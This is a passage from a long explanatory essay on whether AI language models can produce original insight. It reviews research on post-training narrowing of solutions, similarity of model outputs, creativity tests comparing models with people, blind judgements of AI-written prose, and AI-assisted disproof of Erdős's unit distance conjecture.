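Where losses occurred, they came from a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training helped with hard problems, and the whole deficit came from the 2 to 3 per cent on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. That answer was often also the base model's most common wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model usually failed to finish it.

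A model with a better average success rate per attempt can still solve fewer problems over many attempts if it almost never solves a few of them. If a model solves each of two problems in 0.505 per cent of its attempts, it has a 73 per cent chance of solving each within 256 attempts. If it solves the first in 1 per cent of attempts and the second in 0.01 per cent, the average is the same, but the chances become 92 and 2.5 per cent.

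Yang's stuck models resemble the students who began the coin puzzle with a wrong move and rarely recovered. Great insight tends to matter most where the usual answer is wrong, so this weakness could be more serious than it appears from a two-point loss.

The narrowing can be much larger on other tasks. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that require several steps and tools. In one of these, a simulated online shop, a model with 31 billion parameters had 128 attempts at each task. Post-training raised the share of tasks it solved every time from 0 to 26 per cent, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12 to 44 per cent.

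The base version of this model overtook the post-trained version after about three attempts, while the base version of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family needed more than 128. If this trend continued in still larger models, the most capable systems would lose more rare solutions to post-training than weaker ones would. But Oh and colleagues mainly tested post-trained models with extended reasoning turned off, so the result may not apply to the way people now use models for difficult research.

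### When reinforcement learning finds something new

Sun and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability. They invented a new programming language and new puzzles for Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots, so no model could have seen the solutions before. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle in one family.

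Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Once a few attempts began to succeed, the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved under 1 per cent of the puzzles for about another 450 training steps, then its success rate rose sharply until it solved all of them.

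Sun and colleagues also tested whether new skills carry over to other problems, using categories from Boden. The models had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on simpler cases, they could handle harder versions and some new combinations, such as a rotating object inside a rotating box. They did worst on "transformative" problems, such as finding a starting position that makes the ball repeat the same path forever. *OMEGA* (2025), a similar test in mathematics, reports that accuracy usually stayed near zero when a problem required a new strategy. These failures are more discouraging because the problems are far less demanding than Kekulé's ring.

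Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of this length but did not increase the share of them solved within 128 attempts.

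When the researchers instead rewarded solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, the models also began solving problems with 15 to 20. The share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 42 percentage points. On this account, Yue and colleagues saw little expansion in the range of problems their models could solve because the models' training data already included a great deal of mathematics and code.

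Training also worked only when the model had already seen enough relevant examples. Zhang, Neubig and Yue put the same kinds of arithmetic problem in a new setting, with a different story. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to hard problems in that setting if simple examples of it had made up 1 per cent of the original training data, but not if they had made up 0.1 per cent. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar limit. Models that had seen how to chain two problems learned to chain up to five, but models that had only solved the problems separately did not learn to chain them.

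A little teaching can give reinforcement learning a starting point. Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, gave it a teacher's worked solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for their base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by half a point.

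Other 2026 results count against the view that training can only make existing solutions more likely. *KARL* (2026) reports that agents trained to find and use information improved however many attempts they were given, and solved some problems they had failed to solve before. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning started directly from an unfinished base model improved success both on a single attempt and within 32 attempts.

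A model can't be trained on worked solutions to a problem nobody has solved. There may also be no partial progress to reward, because insights often come to people with almost no warning, and a theory that is one idea short of explaining the data may fail as badly as a hopeless one. Long proofs are easier, since a checker can reward each intermediate result. But somebody still has to choose which intermediate results to aim for, and that choice may itself require the insight.

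### Why models give similar answers

Success within *k* attempts doesn't measure how varied a model's solutions are. A model that finds one proof and repeats it gets the same score as a model that finds ten different proofs. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) therefore warns that a higher score can't guarantee that post-training has preserved what a model could do before.

Variety matters even more in open-ended work, where there may be no right answer. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave people and a range of language models the same creative prompts, then compared how much the answers varied within each group. The models did well individually, but their answers were much more alike than people's. The difference remained after accounting for similarities between the models and for differences in how people and models structure their answers.

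*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported a similar effect across a large set of open-ended requests. Models repeated themselves, and different models often gave similar answers. In the best-known example, many models' metaphors about time appeared to fall into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They did not find two groups when they sorted the metaphors by what each compared time to, or when they used several other methods. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as the baseline for similarity. Two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor about time and a soup recipe, whoever writes them. A smaller effect remained after a fairer comparison, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether there is a "hivemind".

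*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) suggests why such studies disagree. Using 25 measures, it found that models tend to say similar things in different words, so the result depends on what researchers compare. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more similar to one another, but different models did not become more alike.

Similarity between models would limit what people gain from using several of them. Suppose any one model has a 10 per cent chance of being able to produce a certain unusual idea in a reasonable number of attempts. The chance that at least one of ten models can do so is 65 per cent if the models are unrelated, but still 10 per cent if they share all their blind spots.

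### Typicality bias and a possible remedy

The people who rate answers during post-training may be part of the reason models give similar answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text to unusual text. A model trained on ratings with this bias learns to write familiar text, even when unusual text would be just as good.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose raters score an answer by its quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Post-training then seeks high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the best solution is

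new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If α equals β, training squares each probability before rescaling, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Among three equally good answers with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the rarest becomes about 80 times less likely, although the raters never thought it was worse.

In this calculation, doubling the temperature would restore the original variety. But when Yue and colleagues raised a real trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems within many attempts than before, but still fewer than the base model. The trained model had learned from an automatic checker, so raters' tastes can't explain all of the narrowing.

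Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 method, is meant to recover variety by changing the request. Someone who wants a joke about coffee asks the model for five jokes and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but asking for a list with probabilities encourages it to include less typical jokes.

Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking for all the answers at once, on questions that have many correct answers. When OpenAI's GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, the simple request covered 93 per cent of the possibilities and a version of Verbalized Sampling covered 87 per cent. With a smaller model, Verbalized Sampling was slightly ahead, at 94 per cent to 92. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably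 increases variety, contrary to the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that the solution must come from training. However, a longer list of answers doesn't necessarily contain better ones.

### Planning a leap before writing

Some ideas require a writer to plan the whole sentence before choosing the first word. Someone making a pun on "bank", for instance, has to think of both money and rivers before writing a sentence that works for both. A language model that chooses one piece of text at a time may produce an opening that has no good continuation.

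In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues tested models on simple artificial tasks. In some, a model had to find new connections in an abstract network of facts, as people do in wordplay, analogies and research. In others, it had to construct new patterns that obeyed rules, a simplified version of designing proteins or mathematics problems. The researchers looked for varied, original answers, so copying a training example didn't count.

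Models trained to predict only the next piece of text memorised too much and planned too little. Models trained to predict several pieces together produced more varied and original answers. These included diffusion models, which start with noise and refine the whole text over several steps.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting the randomness at the beginning. A high temperature adds randomness at every word, so it can spoil a good plan halfway through. Their method, seed-conditioning, gives a model random noise along with the prompt, and the model can write a coherent answer from there. Different noise leads to different answers. Seed-conditioning worked about as well as raising the temperature, and sometimes better. The researchers could check every connection against their artificial network, whereas a scientist with a promising analogy may need years of experiments to test it.

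## Creativity tests and blind judgements of writing

It can take years to find out whether an original idea is good, so researchers often give language models the short creativity tests that psychologists use on people. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas from one prompt. Models usually score higher than the average person but lower than the best people, partly because of how researchers make the comparison.

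### How the two main tests work

The psychologist Jay Olson developed the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* gives *galaxy*, *velvet* and *hurricane* as words a highly creative person might choose, and *cat*, *dog* and *hamster* as more ordinary choices. People take about two minutes on average (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*).

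A program scores the answers. It represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear together in a huge collection of text, and uses these lists to calculate how similar each pair of words is. Then

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

Suppose a list contains *cat*, *dog* and *thimble*. If *cat* and *dog* have a similarity of 0.8 and the other two pairs each have 0.1, the average is 0.33 and the score is 67. If *galaxy* replaces *dog* and has a similarity of 0.1 to both other words, the score rises to 90. The standard version uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs.

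The Alternative Uses Task (AUT) asks for as many uses as possible for a common object, such as a brick. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical answer and using the brick as a paperweight as a more creative one. Researchers can score the number of ideas, the number of categories they fall into, or their originality, which is the measure closest to insight. Human raters used to judge originality, and now programs often do. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between one such program's scores and human raters' scores.

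### Models against people

In 2023, Koivisto and Grassini gave the Alternate Uses Task to 256 people and three chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT. According to Domanti and colleagues, the chatbots did better on average, but the best human participants matched or beat them. Chen and Ding (2023) found in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people on the Divergent Association Task when the model always chose the most likely next word.

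Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, gave both tests to 14 models in early 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. On the AUT, every model beat the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28 per cent) reached the level of the human top tenth. On the DAT, the best models outscored about 80 per cent of people on average, while a small DeepSeek model outscored 23 per cent.

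*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It compares DAT results from 100,000 people with 500 lists from each of a wide range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but no model's average score reached the average for the top half of people.

*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) used a different test, in which each answer is a chain of 20 associated words and the score depends on how far apart their meanings are. Leading models did about as well as a representative group of American adults but worse than professional actors. Human scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, and model scores from 0.69 to 0.83.

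Most of these models are now old. The newest in these studies were tested in October 2026 by Zhuo and colleagues, who gave the DAT to 35 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, both on the DAT and when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't establish how well current models would do.

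### Comparing a model's average with the best people

If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half of people is higher than about 79 per cent of all scores, so a model could beat three-quarters of people and still fall short of it. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found roughly this with GPT-4, which averaged 85.6 at its highest temperature setting, better than 72 per cent of people.

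The same model can also rank as exceptional or merely good, depending on which people it is compared with. Participants in the study by Hubert and colleagues averaged 77 on the DAT, with a standard deviation of about 6. A score of 85.6 would have beaten roughly 92 per cent of them.

A bigger problem is that these studies usually compare a model's average with people chosen for their high scores. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used the DAT itself to identify the most creative tenth of their participants. Some of the 10,000 people in that tenth probably scored high partly by luck and would score lower on a retest. Nobody selected the top tenth of the models' lists in the same way.

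Sorting would have made a large difference on the DAT. In the study by Haase and colleagues, the models' results ranged from worse than 99 per cent of people to better than 99 per cent, and even a single model's results varied widely. Sorting would have made less difference on the AUT, where the models' results mostly clustered between the 60th and 80th percentiles. Haase told the University of Essex that "what's rare for humans is even rarer for LLMs", and her AUT results support this better than her DAT results.

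Domanti and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison of best ideas. They gave the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) to 81 psychology students, and to GPT-4o in 81 separate chats, with a shoe and a fork as the objects. Two experts rated the originality of every idea without knowing where it came from. GPT-4o produced about 44 ideas per chat, compared with 19 per student in the more original half of the students and 12 per student in the less original half.

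| Average originality | GPT-4o | More original students | Less original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| Best three ideas | 2.25 | 2.59 | 2.00 |

GPT-4o's best three ideas were less original than those of the better students, although it had more than twice as many to choose from. Making more attempts didn't make up for the lower chance that each idea would be original. But the researchers had again used the same test to pick the better students, which overstates how original those students are.

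GPT-4o's average originality also varied much less from chat to chat than the students' did from person to person. This is partly because an average of 44 ideas varies less than an average of 12. A model's averages can all look mediocre even if its individual ideas vary a lot.

These comparisons help explain how models could score below the best people on creativity tests and still prove famous conjectures. A test result usually reflects everything a model writes, including its dull answers, while in mathematics a checker can discard the failures. Without an outside checker, models may be poor at picking out their own best answers. In *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were worse than people at picking the most creative idea from a set.

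### What the scores measure

The DAT gives higher scores to words that are further apart in meaning, whether or not anyone had a reason for choosing them. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* compared models with a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary database. No family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature. Most models also scored higher when told to maximise their DAT score than when given the normal instructions.

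A high score on the test may be a sign of creativity in a person without being one in a machine. A person who thinks of *cat* is likely to think of *dog* next, so listing words with widely different meanings takes some ability to get away from the obvious. A computer can produce such a list by picking words at random.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* introduced a version of the test in which every word must also fit a cue, so random nouns fail. Given the cue *unity*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with words such as *fragmentation*, *harmony* and *coalition*. Smaller models generally gave more varied answers, while larger ones kept closer to the cue. The researchers suspect that post-training makes models more cautious, but they did not test this.

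DAT scores also don't match models' abilities on other tasks. GPT-4 averaged about 85 in 2023, but Haase and colleagues got only 77 from its successor, GPT-4o, in 2025. Zhuo and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on which company made the model. On their fitted curve, Mistral's models score about 7 points higher than OpenAI's models of the same size, which is more than the standard deviation among people. The curve also peaks at around 100 billion parameters and is about 3 points lower at a trillion. That decline may not be real, because the type of curve they fitted has to turn down somewhere, and they had to estimate the sizes of OpenAI's models. Either way, it would be odd to conclude from these scores that a medium-sized model is more likely than GPT-5.4 to have a great idea.

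Random answers are less likely to score well on the AUT, because a use for a brick has to make some sense. But the test is decades old, and a model may have been trained on many of the published answers. Qiu and Hu mention that GPT-3 sometimes reproduced material from psychology journals and test manuals. A model can therefore repeat a published use for a brick that would be original if a student thought of it.

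Human ratings are also inconclusive. Zhang, Li and colleagues asked 100 people for uses for a brick and a newspaper, then had each model produce the same number of ideas as each person. Raters found the models' ideas more novel than people's, by a third to two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. They rated GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ideas less appropriate than people's, and GPT-4o's about as appropriate. In Domanti and colleagues' study, however, GPT-4o did worse than the more original students. The two studies used different objects, participants and instructions, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

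Automatic scoring adds another uncertainty when the scorer is a language model. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) compared 24 students with 24 models on inventing words and metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. The models scored 0.52 and the students 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the scoring program was built partly on GPT-4 and may favour the kind of answers that language models give. The students were also writing in a foreign language.

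### Puzzles closer to insight

Divergent thinking is only part of insight, so Zhang, Li and colleagues also gave their models and human participants several kinds of puzzle. On three-word puzzles like *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than people's, and GPT-4o's was 35 points higher.

The models also did better on riddles that mislead the solver. In one of these, two people play five games of checkers and each wins an even number of games, with no draws. This seems impossible if the solver assumes they are playing each other. But the models did worse than people on a separate task meant to measure whether someone changes how they see a problem.

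Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models' success probably comes from something other than genuine creative thinking. That is plausible for old riddles, which a model may have seen with their solutions. But a model can reach a real solution by a method people don't use, so the result is better evidence that these models didn't think like people than that they couldn't have good ideas.

### From the top tenth to great insight

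Even a perfect score on these tests would be little evidence of great insight. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and other measures of creativity, which is weak, though stronger than for any other individual trait it examined. If both measures follow bell curves, people in the top tenth on divergent thinking average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that measure, but only 0.47 (1.75 × 0.27) above the mean on the other measures, ahead of about 68 per cent of people.

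Scoring in the top tenth is also far more common than being able to produce a great insight. Haase and colleagues compared the models' AUT answers with those of 151 people, so the top tenth was about 15 people. If one person in a million can produce a great insight, the chance that a random group of 151 includes such a person is about 0.015 per cent. For a group of 100,000, the chance is still only about 10 per cent. A model that beat everyone in either study might still be far less capable of great insight than Darwin was.

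The tests also leave out most of what made the famous ideas hard to have. Nobody taking the AUT has to choose a problem, learn a field or keep working after months of failure. Kekulé had to work out which assumption about carbon chains to doubt, and being able to list ten unrelated nouns would not have been enough for that. So a model that does badly on these tests might still make a great discovery.

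### Poems and prose

Blind judgements of writing are closer to real creative work than creativity tests are, because readers respond to a finished piece. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary readers couldn't reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets and rated ChatGPT's more highly. They suggested that readers preferred the AI poems because those poems were easier to understand. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* describes similar results for images, videos and other texts, with people often doing no better than chance even when they felt sure.

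Readers' preference for easy poems is weak evidence that those poems are great, since many great poems are difficult. Experts have judged AI writing more harshly. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' stories passed tests of creative writing three to ten times less often than professional writers' stories.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared expert and ordinary readers directly. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each passage of up to 450 words, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5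 Pro received the same instructions.

For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers then bought the complete works, divided them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words. They left the original passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data, and checked that the generated passages didn't copy the books.

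The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons in which readers chose the model's passage. The figures for prompting are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompting alone | Trained on the author's books |
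|---|---|---|
| Expert writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Expert writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

With prompting alone, the experts clearly preferred the human writers, while the general readers thought the models wrote better. After the extra training, both groups preferred the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages to human ones.

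The training seems to have removed habits that made the models' writing recognisable, such as frequent clichés. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of those by the trained models. Before the training, experts were much less likely to choose a passage that the detector flagged, but this effect largely disappeared afterwards.

### What training on one author implies

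GPT-4o's ordinary prose was therefore a poor guide to what it could learn to write. Training it on one author's books and then generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, a tiny fraction of the cost of building a new model. Models trained on more of an author's text did no better than those trained on less. This suggests the training mostly redirected abilities GPT-4o already had, although the study didn't test that.

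These results fit the argument that a text predictor learns a wide range of writing rather than an average. Post-training gives a chatbot one habitual voice, which the novelist Vauhini Vara calls "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". A model trained further on Han Kang's books no longer has to write in that voice. The results also count against Cropley's claim that language models can't get past the boundary between amateur and professional creativity, because several of the human writers have since won major fellowships or signed with leading publishers.

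But the experts compared the models with talented early-career writers imitating authors such as Han Kang, not with those authors themselves. The researchers also supplied the content of each passage, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent the characters or events. And a 450-word passage is too short to show whether a model can build a plot or develop a theme over a whole novel.

The method also needs a collection of books by the author it is meant to match. In Boden's terms, the trained models were exploring a style that somebody else had created. A model might instead find a new style by mixing several authors, or by trying many variations and keeping the best, though somebody would then have to recognise which was best.

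General readers would be poor judges, because they agreed on which passage was better written barely more often than expected by chance. The expert writers agreed much more often, but the researchers paid them $75 for every ten judgements of quality. At that rate, comparing each of a million new passages with one other passage would cost $7.5 million.

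## Two mathematical discoveries whose ideas can be traced

Language models train on far more text than any scientist could read, so one might expect them to connect facts that no single person knows. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel asked why none of them had made a discovery this way, and the AI researcher Cole Wyeth claimed that language models had not produced a single new insight. Two strong counterexamples followed within about a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and in August Claude made the largest advance since the 1970s on a question about the Riemann zeta function. Both proofs are short, and mathematicians have worked out where most of the ideas came from.

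### The daydreaming proposal

Gwern Branwen took up Patel's question in *LLM Daydreaming*. Tens of millions of people had made serious use of chatbots since late 2022, so even very rare insights should have turned up by then. Branwen suggested that models, unlike people, don't keep learning after training, because their connections stay fixed, and don't keep thinking when they aren't working on anything. People's idle thinking may bring them a pun, an old worry or, once in a lifetime, a brilliant idea.

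Branwen proposed giving models something similar:

1. Pick two facts at random from a large store.
2. Ask a model for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a hypothesis.
3. Ask a second model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

A store of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs, and each added idea creates at least 1,000 more, so the process wouldn't run out of material. But nearly all the pairs would produce nothing useful. Branwen guessed that this background thinking could cost up to 20 times as much as a model's ordinary work, which few users would want to pay for. The proposal, like Poincaré's account of his unconscious mind, is a search followed by a selection, and it works only if the second model is good at checking ideas. Branwen thought it might be, because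 laughing at a pun is easier than making one, but also worried that the search would turn up bad ideas that the second model would wrongly accept.

Neither of the 2026 discoveries needed random daydreaming. In both cases a person gave the model a problem, so we can't tell from them whether a model would find a connection nobody had asked for.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

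Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, then a point five steps away in a straight line is one unit away. So is a point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives each point 12 partners instead of four. With a spacing of 1/√65, each point has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². For the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs is about

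*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. The extra exponent, *c*/log log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the pairs increase only slightly faster than the points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3), which left plenty of room for him to be wrong.

He was wrong. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The original proof didn't give a value for *δ*, but *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) showed that 0.014 works. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, that means roughly 1 per cent more pairs with each doubling of the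 points, on top of the growth Erdős expected.

By July the best known value was about 0.036, according to Terence Tao's post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) on his blog, What's new. If we take both formulas at face value, even this exponent gives more unit distances than Erdős's grid only when *n* has more than 100 million digits, so nobody would have noticed the improvement by experimenting with dots.

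### Where the construction came from

The new arrangement grew out of the number theory behind Erdős's grid. We can write the point *a* steps across and *b* steps up as *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some primes that can't be factored among ordinary whole numbers do split into two factors among these:

5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*)

Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives 4 + 7*i* or 8 − *i*, for example, which correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of squares. Each additional prime of this kind doubles a point's partners. But it also makes the grid larger, multiplying the number of points by roughly the size of the prime. In Tao's rough calculation, if the primes are all about as large as *T*, then

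extra exponent ≈ log 2/log *T*

This is 0.15 for primes near 100 and 0.05 for primes near a million. Erdős's grid runs out of small primes and requires larger ones, so its advantage shrinks.

OpenAI's model avoided larger primes by changing the number system. The numbers above have two whole-number coordinates, *a* and *b*. If we also allow √3, a typical number is *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3, which has four. Mathematicians call the number of coordinates the degree. In a system of degree 20, a single prime can split into ten pairs of factors, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose one factor from each pair. By raising the degree further, the model could give each point more partners using the same few primes. The points form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and projecting that grid onto the plane gives the final arrangement.

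In number systems of high degree, points tend to spread out, which makes the grid less efficient. Factorisation also partly breaks down, so a choice of factors may not correspond to any actual number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the ideas that solved these two problems back to earlier work in algebraic number theory. Golod and Shafarevich had built infinite towers of number systems in which the spreading stays limited. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes keep splitting at every level of such a tower.

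For the factorisation problem, the model used a counting argument much like one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. If a million choices of factors fall into a thousand classes, at least one class must contain a thousand or more choices, and dividing one member of a class by another gives an actual number.

The new step was letting the degree grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane. Sawin explains that people were unlikely to try this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggests that a richer one would help.

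Even this step has precedents. In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) compares it to a familiar trick. The numbers 0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 14 produce 26 different sums but only 25 different differences. Combining *d* copies of the set gives 26*ᵈ* sums and 25*ᵈ* differences, so the ratio of sums to differences grows without limit as *d* increases. The unit distance construction also starts with a small gain and magnifies it by adding dimensions.

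Soon after OpenAI's announcement, somebody used Anthropic's Mythos model to find a construction that needs less number theory. Tao places it between the other two:

| Construction | Degree | Number of primes | Extra exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | Fixed | Grows | *c*/log log *n* |
| Mythos | Grows | Grows | *c*/log log log *n* |
| OpenAI | Grows | Fixed | *c* |

Tao can easily imagine a different history in which a person or an AI found the middle construction first and later refined it into OpenAI's. On that view, the discovery was two moderate steps rather than one enormous one.

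### What nine mathematicians made of it

The nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* agreed that the proof was correct and impressive, but they differed on how original it was.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening considering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He didn't claim that this was what had happened.

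Gowers then suggested a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If writing down the hints takes *k* yes-or-no choices, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2*ᵏ* + *t*

because an expert with no hints could try all 2*ᵏ* combinations. Ten choices give about a thousand combinations, while thirty give about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. A later one, which Sawin supplied, would be to let the degree grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspected that the whole list would be fairly short. He thought Guth and Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture, which relied on several surprising ideas, would need a much longer one.

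A short hint can still be very surprising. "Look for a counterexample" is a single yes-or-no choice, but Gowers had never thought of it. He thought it should count as more than one choice because most experts believed Erdős. If they had put the chance that Erdős was wrong at 1 in 32, for example, the hint would count as five choices.

Arul Shankar gave the model the most credit, writing that current systems "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". He had read its reasoning, which OpenAI published in abridged form. The model mostly looked for a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. In one passage it suggested that a very high degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

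Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, was less surprised once he saw the details. In hindsight, he thought the construction was a natural but far from trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something almost everyone believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory well to find it. Few people met even two or three of these conditions. Bloom thought the model succeeded by combining wide technical knowledge with "superhuman levels of patience". He also thought some geometers would be disappointed, because the proof contains no powerful new geometric tools.

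Jacob Tsimerman's experience supports the point about patience. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems whose degree stayed below some limit. He thought of letting the degree grow, but such attempts are hard to keep track of, take a long time and often fail. He suspects that AI systems can work for longer "in more treacherous waters" without becoming overwhelmed. He also warned against calling the idea obvious in hindsight.

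Melanie Matchett Wood put more weight on whether experts had turned their attention to the problem. She believes that if somebody had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also noted that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. If a person left out those references, readers would assume that the person had come up with the ideas independently, but we can't assume that about a model whose training included much of the literature.

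Daniel Litt blamed the way mathematicians organise their work. Specialists may fix on one belief about a problem, or may not know the field that contains the answer, and he thinks mathematics has missed some good research as a result. The discovery was the first result an AI had produced on its own that Litt found exciting in itself. Victor Wang pointed out that number theorists had long used systems of increasing degree to solve other problems. He also wondered whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI company to benefit from their work.

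Noga Alon wrote that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, and that many excellent researchers had tried it and failed. But as Bloom noted, most of them were probably trying to prove the conjecture. Because the conjecture was false, any attempt to prove it would have failed, so eighty years of failed proofs are weak evidence that a disproof was hard to find.

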